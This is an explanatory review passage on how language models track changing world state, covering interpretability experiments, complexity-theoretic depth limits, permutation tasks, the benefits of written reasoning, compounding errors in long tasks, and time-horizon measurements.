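A model may use less information than it stores. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, separated the two by controlling which earlier tokens the model could access when it answered a question. The model first processed a description of some boxes and their contents, followed by "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". When it answered, they blocked its access to everything before the question except this last sentence. The sentence names no objects, but the model had computed the sentence's vectors after processing the objects' locations, so those vectors could contain the answer.

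The unmodified models answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. The researchers then trained a small addition that changes only how the question and answer tokens read earlier tokens, leaving the stored vectors as the original model had produced them. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 100% in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy never exceeded 25% after the same amount of training with the descriptions visible. So the operation leaves a record of the objects, but the unmodified model rarely retrieves it.

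The unmodified model uses the record to find the earlier line it needs. In one test, a short program sets a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, and then a = b + 1, so a becomes 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the stored vectors of the last line with those from a program that had the same values but ended in a = c + 1. The unmodified model then answered 21 in 64% of cases, up from less than 1%. When they also hid the line c = 20, it stopped answering 21. The vectors had therefore indicated which line to read, and the model did the addition afterward.

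Even the trained version mainly recovered the value the operation had read, here b's, and added 1 to it when asked for a. It recovered almost nothing about variables the operation didn't mention. This is less than an updated world state, but more than Tang and colleagues' probes found at the operations. The training may also have taught the addition to compute something new from the vectors, and the tests covered only one operation at a time.

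A newer and larger model provides some evidence of a running state. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave gemma-4-26b histories in which two swaps moved four objects around. They then replaced the vectors at the second swap with those from a history with a different first swap. The locations the model reported shifted toward the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time. The vectors at the second swap therefore seem to carry some of the effects of the first, although the ranges overlap and the result comes from one model. With three or more swaps, the model's tracking broke down, but it could still report the last swap.

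### When an old value wins

Some updates require no inference because the text states the new value, as when a user says that visual material suits them best and later says that they prefer reading. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that models still fail at such updates when a value changes many times. In one test, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were earlier values of the right variable. The model made almost no errors on texts of the same length without repeated changes, so length alone didn't cause the failures.

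They trained a probe to read the current value from the final vector. On preference dialogues where the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% when they shuffled the labels. This is clearer evidence than the propositional probes provided that a model can have information it doesn't use, because nobody had instructed or trained these models to answer wrongly.

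Guo and colleagues explain the error as a competition for attention. In a simplified model with one layer, the share of attention that goes to the current value is

$$\frac{e^{s_c/T}}{e^{s_c/T} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $s_c$ is the current value's attention score, $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the scores of the $k$ old values, and $T$ controls how strongly differences in score matter. Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as any single old one. With two old values it has 3/5 of the total, but with nine it has only 3/12. It becomes less likely to win even though nothing about it has changed.

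Shifting attention toward the current value in selected heads raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%. A simpler version with a fixed shift raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%. The method needs a separate program to identify the current value first, so it tests the explanation but isn't a practical way to find the state.

### A fresh reconstruction for every subgoal

The studies of put, remove and swap tested models on questions, not planning, so applying their results to plans is an inference. If a model stores no updated state, it has to reconstruct the relevant facts from the history each time it sets a subgoal, and it can make a mistake each time. If each reconstruction is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the probability of getting all 50 right in a long task is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Real errors are probably not independent, since the same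 confusing passage can cause the same mistake repeatedly. Many wrong facts also don't affect the plan.

This kind of failure should also look different from a wrong entry in a stored state. An incremental tracker that misses an update would keep acting on the same error, so its subgoals would at least agree with each other. A model that reconstructs the state at each step could represent the key as in the agent's hand at one step, in the drawer at the next, and in the hand again after that, so its subgoals could contradict each other even though the situation hadn't changed. But one bad reconstruction needn't affect the next unless the agent has acted on it or written it down.

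The inference is weakest for agents that reason in writing. Tang and colleagues, like Oh and Demberg, used fairly short texts, required immediate answers, and tested models that are older and smaller than those that now run as agents. A model that writes out the new state can read it later like any other text. The information at the box number, the more specific signal, fades as operations accumulate, and Tang and colleagues suggest that written steps also help by shortening the stretch over which it has to last. Dai and Fan compared 13 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of them could track, and the median model could track 4.6 times as many. In gemma-4-26b, it also undid the effect of the replaced vectors in 38 of 39 cases, because the model went back over the history.

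Long histories remain difficult for reasoning models. Guo and colleagues gave two such models logs in which 2,048 handoffs moved parcels among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's responses ran out of space before it answered. Both models were right in all 40 cases when given the final state directly, so the difficulty lay in reconstructing that state from the log.

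Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how state tracking affects action in a small file system. An agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been toggled, but not whether the file was now locked. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files were on locked ones. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, and keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt made little difference in episodes of eight turns. Most of the benefit came from working out again which files were locked before each command.

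Outdated notes could even cause errors. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then locked it with a toggle. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases if its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 if they weren't. When it reasoned again with the notes present, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the file had also been toggled earlier in the history, and numbering the toggle announcements roughly halved such errors. Both findings suggest that the model was confusing one toggle with another.

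Missed updates still account for few of the violations in the ordinary runs without reasoning. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 attempts on locked log files, 106 involved files that the history had explicitly described as locked and that no toggle had changed since. The model answered questions about locks like these almost perfectly. In another set of tests, placing an accurate table of every lock right before the command lowered the share of bad attempts only from 49% to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. The reasoning must therefore both recover the state and connect it to what the agent is allowed to do next.

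## Can a transformer keep up with a long chain of changes?

A message that somebody has toggled a file's lock shows whether the file is now locked only if you know its previous state, so in a run of such messages each update depends on the one before. A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers. With one update per layer, Othello-GPT would run out of layers in a 60-move game, and a larger model with 80 layers could follow at most 80 changes.

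A longer log of changes gives a transformer more vectors to process in parallel but no more layers, so it needs a way to combine the changes without applying them one at a time.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

Researchers study this problem with permutation composition. Five objects stand in a row, a text lists rearrangements such as "swap places 1 and 3", and the model has to give the final order out of 120 possible orders. Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements $S_5$ and the task of combining a sequence of them the word problem for $S_5$.

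Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose this task because many others reduce to it, meaning that every instance of those tasks can be mechanically translated into an instance of this one. Barrington proved in the 1980s that evaluating a logical expression, or following any machine with a fixed number of states, can be translated into rearrangements of five objects. With that translation, a model that could handle every list of rearrangements could handle those tasks too.

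Tracking swaps can also be translated into familiar tasks, which shows that those tasks can be at least as hard. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the example of five people who each hold a coin and trade with one another. Working out who ends up with the one odd coin requires following a permutation. They also found a sequence of 12 chess moves that exchanges two pieces, so tracking a chessboard is at least as hard as tracking swaps when the notation gives only the squares a piece moves from and to.

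Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem becomes this hard. With three objects, two running counts determine the final order. One records whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the other counts rotations in threes. A model can count over a whole text at once, so it doesn't need more layers for a longer list. The problem can't be broken down into counts this way when there are five objects.

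### Eight swaps in three layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can follow $T$ changes in about $\log_2 T$ layers. Their method relies on the fact that rearrangements can be grouped freely, as long as they stay in order:

$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4).$$

The model can therefore combine neighboring changes into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which is called an associative scan. For example, the order ABCDE might go through eight swaps, first of the objects in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, and finally 3 and 5. The table shows what each group of swaps would do to ABCDE.

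| Layer | Groups of swaps and their effect on ABCDE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: BCADE; 3–4: EBDCA; 5–6: ADCEB; 7–8: CBEDA |
| 2 | 1–4: ECDAB; 5–8: CDBEA |
| 3 | 1–8: DACBE |

The last row comes from reading CDBEA as an instruction to take the third object, then the fourth, second, fifth and first. Applying this to ECDAB gives DACBE, the same result as making all eight swaps in turn.

The second layer computes the combined effect of swaps 5 to 8 before the model has computed the order of the objects after swap 4. It stores this effect as a rule for turning any starting order into the order after swap 8. A probe for the order after swap 5 or 6 might therefore find nothing, even in a model that always gets the final answer right.

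Each extra layer doubles the number of changes a transformer can track, so 16 layers could in principle handle 65,536. But Liu and colleagues' construction needs vectors with $2|Q| + 2$ numbers, where $|Q|$ is the number of possible states. Five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, so tracking their order takes vectors with 242 numbers. If ten objects can each be in any of seven boxes, there are $7^{10}$ states, or about 282 million, so a model would have to track the objects separately or use some other shortcut.

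Trained models don't always make full use of their depth either. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, a set called $A_5$. The models learned from the correct state at every step. In one pass, they could follow about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Combining changes in pairs would give 4, 16 and 256. The two smaller models did better than that, so a layer can presumably combine more than two changes. The largest did worse, in tests that stopped at 128 steps.

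### Is there a way around the extra layers?

A cleverer method might need no extra layers. Complexity theorists study such questions with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, unrelated to the groups of attention heads described earlier.

The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that such networks can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input's length, and each gate can count how many of its inputs are on. In $\mathsf{NC}^1$, each gate has only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. The associative scan puts the five-object problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and Barrington proved that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

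Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if the number of bits it uses for each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Composing rearrangements of five objects is complete for the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it correctly at every length in one pass.

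Theorists generally believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, but nobody has proved it. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a logic paper from November, lists the question as open, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), from the same month, still calls the answer a conjecture. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that an OpenAI paper broke a four-decade barrier for weaker networks, which have three layers and no counting gates, but this does not separate the two classes.

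Only the impossibility result depends on the conjecture that the classes differ. Whether or not they do, one pass stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and a logarithmic number of layers is enough. If the classes were the same, a fixed-depth method would exist, although training might never find it.

Another limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real models do, provably can't track a single light switch through an unlimited number of flips. But these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't predict whether a particular model will fail after 50 changes or 50,000.

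### Why a running memory doesn't always help

State-space models look better suited to this task. They read a text from left to right and update a stored vector $h$ at each token:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ represents the token and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. This resembles incremental tracking, yet Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known models of this type, S4 and Mamba, stay within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ as well.

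The reason is the restricted form of the $A$ matrices. An early token's effect on a later state depends on the product of all the $A$ matrices in between. S4 uses the same matrix every time, so the product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrices vary but are diagonal, so multiplying them only multiplies matching entries, and their order makes no difference. These restrictions make the models easy to run in parallel, but they also mean that a network of fixed depth can compute the products. The order of swaps does matter. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, while the reverse order gives CABDE.

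Merrill and colleagues then trained several kinds of model on three tasks that each have 60 possible states. On $A_5$ and another task in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The second task is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so a fixed-depth solution exists, at least for Boolean circuits, but training didn't produce one. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer for any length, as did a version of S4 in which each token could set the whole matrix.

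Newer designs use this freedom. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, multiplies its stored state by a matrix of the form

$$\alpha\,(I - \beta k k^{\top}),$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the vector $k$ depend on the token. Suppose $k$ has length 1 and points along the difference between two coordinates. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the matrix exchanges those coordinates, which is exactly a swap. If $\beta$ can't exceed 1, it can blend or erase but not exchange.

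In theory, the version of Gated DeltaNet that allows $\beta$ up to 2 can track any system with a finite number of states. Trained models have only partly achieved this. The study that reports the light-switch limit also introduces StateBench, a test with up to 64,000 changes. Models with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, including swaps of variables. The transformers didn't fully learn the task even at those lengths. This version of Gated DeltaNet did, and it kept working up to about ten times the training length before getting worse. A 7-billion-parameter model that combines such layers with attention, trained on ordinary text, did no better than guessing on the swaps at any length.

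### Four possible algorithms

A theorem about what a transformer could do doesn't establish what a trained one does. Li, Guo and Andreas compared four algorithms that a trained model might use and worked out what patterns each would produce in the model's vectors.

- The sequential algorithm applies one action per layer, so the vector at token $t$ holds the correct state $s_t$ only from layer $t$ on.
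- The parallel algorithm finds the state in a fixed number of layers. It works for three objects, by counting, but no such method is known for five.
- The associative algorithm is the scan described above. After layer $l$, the vector at token $t$ represents the combined effect of the last $2^l$ actions: $h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the final arrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, a property called its parity. It then uses a scan to find the rest.

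In the eight-swap example, the last token's vector would cover swaps 7 and 8 after one layer, swaps 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three.

Linear probes can tell some of these apart. At each layer, the researchers checked how often a probe could read the state $s_t$ from the vector at token $t$. They also used a form of patching, in which they changed the first action in a sequence and then restored the original vectors at one layer for every token up to a chosen point. If the original answer came back, those vectors must still have contained the information about the first action that the answer needed. In the example, that information would be at token 2 after the first layer, token 4 after the second and token 8 after the third.

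| Algorithm | States a probe can read | Where the first action's information is |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the same number more with each layer | moves one token per layer |
| Parallel | all of them after a fixed number of layers | goes straight to the last token |
| Associative | about twice as many with each layer | moves twice as far with each layer |
| Parity-associative | as above, but parity is readable early everywhere | parity goes straight to the last token and the rest moves as above |

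Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three objects and another million for five objects, and trained models to give the state after every action. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers. That is too few to make 100 updates one after another, but enough for a scan, which needs seven layers.

Each trained model matched either the associative algorithm or the parity-associative one, and probing and patching always gave the same result. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes matched different algorithms. None matched the sequential algorithm, and none matched the parallel one even with three objects, where a fixed-depth method exists. A model that follows one of these algorithms must show the matching traces, but the traces don't prove that it follows the algorithm exactly.

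Like the models Tang and colleagues studied, these don't update a stored state step by step. But they have to combine the swaps themselves. They can't just collect names from the text, because a list of swaps doesn't name the object in each place.

### The parity shortcut

Every swap changes an arrangement from even to odd or back. A model can therefore find the parity of the final order by counting the odd actions, whatever sequence the actions came in. The eight swaps above must give an even arrangement, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. In the parity-associative models, some attention heads in the early layers attended mainly to odd actions, as expected if they were counting them. The other models had no such heads.

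The shortcut halves the number of possible orders to 60, but the model still has to combine the actions in sequence to pick the right one. Li, Guo and Andreas found signs that models that used the shortcut did this in a brittle way, perhaps partly by memorizing. On sequences longer than those in training, there was a range of lengths at which these models still got the parity right but often gave the wrong order. Models that used the plain associative algorithm lost track of both at the same length, and they generally kept track of the order for longer than the models that used the shortcut.

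The difference appeared early in training. Parity-associative models learned parity over the whole sequence before they learned the states, while associative models learned both together, and faster. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch usually learned the parity shortcut. The researchers could push models toward the shortcut by training them on parity first. A model's accuracy on ordinary test sequences is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle longer ones, because two models with equal scores may be using different methods.

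### Writing each state down

Written reasoning avoids the depth limit because each token a model writes starts a new pass. If the model writes "BACDE" after the first swap, the next pass can read that order, apply the second swap and write "BCADE". Each pass then makes only one update, which a few layers can handle. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that language models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty combining many. Writing down each state lets the model handle the events one at a time.

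Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that, under standard conjectures, a transformer can follow any machine with a fixed number of states if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the input's length. This result covers the five-object problem. A fixed number of steps isn't enough, because a fixed number of passes still amounts to a network of fixed depth.

He and colleagues tested this with their small transformers. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement were right every time, on inputs up to length 128. The extra tokens helped only if they contained these intermediate results. When the researchers replaced the results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing at random among the 60 states (1.7%). Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

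Larger models don't necessarily track long chains of changes well, even when they can write out their reasoning. He and colleagues gave the same problem to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Qwen3-32B, with its full reasoning, named the correct final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations but only 29% after eight. Without the reasoning, no model in the family scored above 3%. The errors that remain with reasoning may occur because a model that writes out its states can still misread a rotation or copy an orientation wrongly.

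Language models can solve some competition mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of such problems, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Bigger models can thus handle harder problems in a single pass, but the share of problems that required written reasoning stayed about the same. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made almost no difference, since the model could still find the one that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning.

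### How hard are the changes that an agent meets?

The five-object problem is a worst case. Merrill and colleagues point out that Kim and Schuster's box task, in the format they examined, is not among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. This is likely because "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names both the object and its new place, so a model can locate the apple from the last operation on it alone. "Alice and Carl trade coins" doesn't name the coins, so a model also needs the earlier trades to work out who holds which coin.

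*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* divides changes into four levels, which correspond to ways of setting a variable in a program:

| Level | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | let x = 4 | the only assignment |
| New value | x = 4, later x = 2 | the latest assignment |
| Change to its own value | x = x + 5 | the value before it, and so on back |
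| Exchange with another variable | swap x and y | the histories of both variables |

Much of an agent's log belongs to the first two levels. An observation such as "the drawer is empty" gives the new value regardless of what happened before. The lock toggles in Mouseli and Moayedi's test belong to the third level, as do running totals of stock or money. Programs also contain many hard cases. The researchers sampled real Python code and counted the steps at which a different value could have changed the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, but another large group had very many.

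Current frontier models show the same divide. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on StateBench's two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their accuracy fell to chance at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. They may have written down too few intermediate states, or made errors that later steps carried forward. The depth limit alone can't explain the drop, since it applies to a single pass and reasoning models can write down as many states as they have room for.

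The program around an agent can also store the state. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that this helps with deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. The program lists the points it has visited and those it has just reached, and needs to be told only whether one point connects directly to another. For $N$ points, it makes at most $N^2$ such queries and stores a little over $3N$ bits. A transformer with limited written reasoning could solve every case by itself only if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contained a class of problems that theorists believe is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Searching for a route is a simple form of planning, so storing the state outside the model can extend what an agent can plan as well as what it can remember.

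The depth limit affects an agent's plans mainly when the model must choose its next subgoal immediately after many changes that build on one another, and neither its notes nor a fresh observation gives the result. This can happen when an agent deletes files right after a long series of lock toggles. The limit is not the problem when an agent goes back to a drawer for a key it has already taken, because a single action moved the key and even a model with very few layers can follow one change.

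## Do models lose the thread even when the plan is given to them?

A model that writes down each new state no longer depends on its number of layers, but it still has to get every update right. A long task may need hundreds of updates, and one mistake can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that researchers often mistake these errors for bad planning. They distinguish planning, which is choosing the steps and their order, from execution, which is carrying them out. The paper partly responds to a dispute about puzzles.

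### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but models began to fail at about eight disks. On all four puzzles, every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

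The researchers then put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. A model that lacked only a plan should have done better once it had one, so this result suggests that the models have trouble carrying out the plan.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objects to the design of the tests. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argues that the lists of moves for the Tower of Hanoi were too long, because at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 disks.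 Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In somebody else's replication, one model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials. This shows that the models can express the method in code, but not that they can keep track of the disks themselves, because the computer running the program does that.

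Neither objection applies to the small River Crossing puzzles. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find the solution, and only about its first four moves in this puzzle were valid. A mistake that early looks more like bad planning than a slip in carrying out a long procedure, so execution errors can't explain all of the failures.

### A task that needs no planning

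Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model has the plan and all the necessary knowledge from the start. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn then gives the model one or more of these words, called keys. The model has to look up their values and add them to a running total. With $K$ keys per turn, the update is

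$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} D[k_{t,i}], \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

where $D[k]$ is the value of key $k$. The keys are the plan, the dictionary is the knowledge, and the total $S_t$ is the world state.

The researchers measure success in three ways. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model makes a particular update correctly, even if it started from a wrong total. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn, which may contain several steps. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. The table shows a made-up run with one key per turn, using values from the researchers' prompt.

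| Key | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Turn correct? | Task correct so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | yes | yes |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 57 | yes | yes |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | −9 | no | no |
| cable | −32 | −39 | −41 | yes | no |

The last turn counts as correct because adding −32 to the model's own total of −9 gives −41, but the run as a whole has already failed.

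### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and that it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $H$ steps without an error is then $p^H$. To find the length at which this chance falls to some level $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

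Sinha and colleagues call $H_s$ the horizon length. The table gives rounded values.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so $H_{0.5}$ is about $0.69/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model can complete but would barely register on a test of single steps, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

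The formula also shows why success in the Tower of Hanoi can drop steeply. Suppose a model has an even chance of making all 255 moves for eight disks correctly, which takes a step accuracy of about 99.7%. At the same accuracy, its chance is about 25% with nine disks and 6% with ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. So success can collapse even if the model gets no worse at individual moves in larger puzzles. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning, though.

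### Where the formula breaks down

Sinha and colleagues ran the task on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. They gave one key per turn and told the models to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would not reach that failure rate until turn 69.

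Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the task needs no extra knowledge or planning. Taking a majority vote among many answers from a smaller model didn't produce the same gain.

The formula's first assumption, a constant error rate, was wrong because turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The second, that models never correct themselves, isn't strictly true either. When the researchers told models to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 models that reasoned in writing did better at first, but the checks made their transcripts much longer, so they ran out of room sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

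The researchers split up the task to find out which part was hard. Models were nearly perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. In a third test, each turn gave the number itself instead of a key, and the model had to add it to the running total. Models did much better on this test than on the full task, but their accuracy still slowly declined.

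Sinha and colleagues conclude that managing the state is the main difficulty. The third test suggests that the difficulty is more specifically in combining lookup with addition, since the models kept the total fairly well when they didn't also have to look up the next number. Without written reasoning, a model can't note down the value it has found before adding it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

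Turn accuracy might fall because the transcript gets longer, or because the transcript contains the model's own mistakes, which make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a flawless history, but planted errors still reduced their accuracy. Greater size therefore largely solved the problem of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

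A likely cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a transcript full of wrong totals is another wrong total. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good examples for the model to imitate.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than plausible continuations of the text, and the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which left less for the model to imitate. They also found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier totals. Presumably the models recalculated the sum from the keys. Similarly, Mouseli and Moayedi's agent did best when it worked out afresh which files were locked.

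Written reasoning doesn't always keep a model accurate. Gemma 3 models still lost accuracy when given a history that contained both reasoning and planted errors. A simpler remedy, deleting all but the most recent turns, helped Gemma 3 12B stay accurate much longer without reasoning. This works here because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. An agent that kept only its last few actions would often lose information it needed.

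Self-conditioning matters for plans because it makes errors cluster. If each mistake makes the next more likely, some runs will go a long time without errors while others make them more and more often, and an average error rate will describe neither kind well. Self-conditioning also offers another explanation for why an agent keeps searching for a key it already has, which is that the agent may be repeating the pattern of its earlier steps, regardless of how it represents the key. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of failures in three sets of labeled agent runs resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that such judgments are subjective.

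### How many steps at once?

In another experiment, the researchers supplied all the keys in a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, reached that accuracy with more than six keys. The depth limit that applies to chains of swaps doesn't explain this failure, because numbers can be added in any order.

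Reasoning models did far better. These figures are from 2025, and all of the models are now out of date.

| Model | Keys added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps. Written reasoning also helped in a version of the task that used products of 2 × 2 matrices, where, unlike in addition, order matters. Models without it couldn't multiply even two matrices, and those with it could multiply many more.

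### One number in plain sight

The running sum is a good test of whether a model can repeat a simple update reliably. It is a much weaker test of whether a model can maintain a rich world state, because the state is a single number, and the model's last answer puts that number in the transcript just before the next key arrives. Every key changes the total, so the model never has to work out which facts an event affects. By comparison, even the box task has seven boxes, and an operation on one usually leaves the others unchanged.

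A wrong total also never makes the next step impossible, since any number can be added to any total, so the task can't produce an inconsistent subgoal. It can only show that a model may end up in the wrong state while following a correct plan.

In one way the task is harder than real work, because nothing corrects the total. If a real agent's plan wrongly assumes it has the key, the mistake will show when the door doesn't open. Real agents can also use a program for arithmetic, so a poor score on the running sum doesn't mean an agent would get its accounts wrong. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task isn't enough for long real-world tasks, which involve many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

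### Task lengths in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Sinha and colleagues borrow the 50% threshold for their own horizon, but measure it in steps instead of hours.

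The two measures can't be converted into each other. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work could be divided among many people. Adding 2,176 numbers could be divided in the same way. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

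In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons were doubling every seven months. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements and added tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

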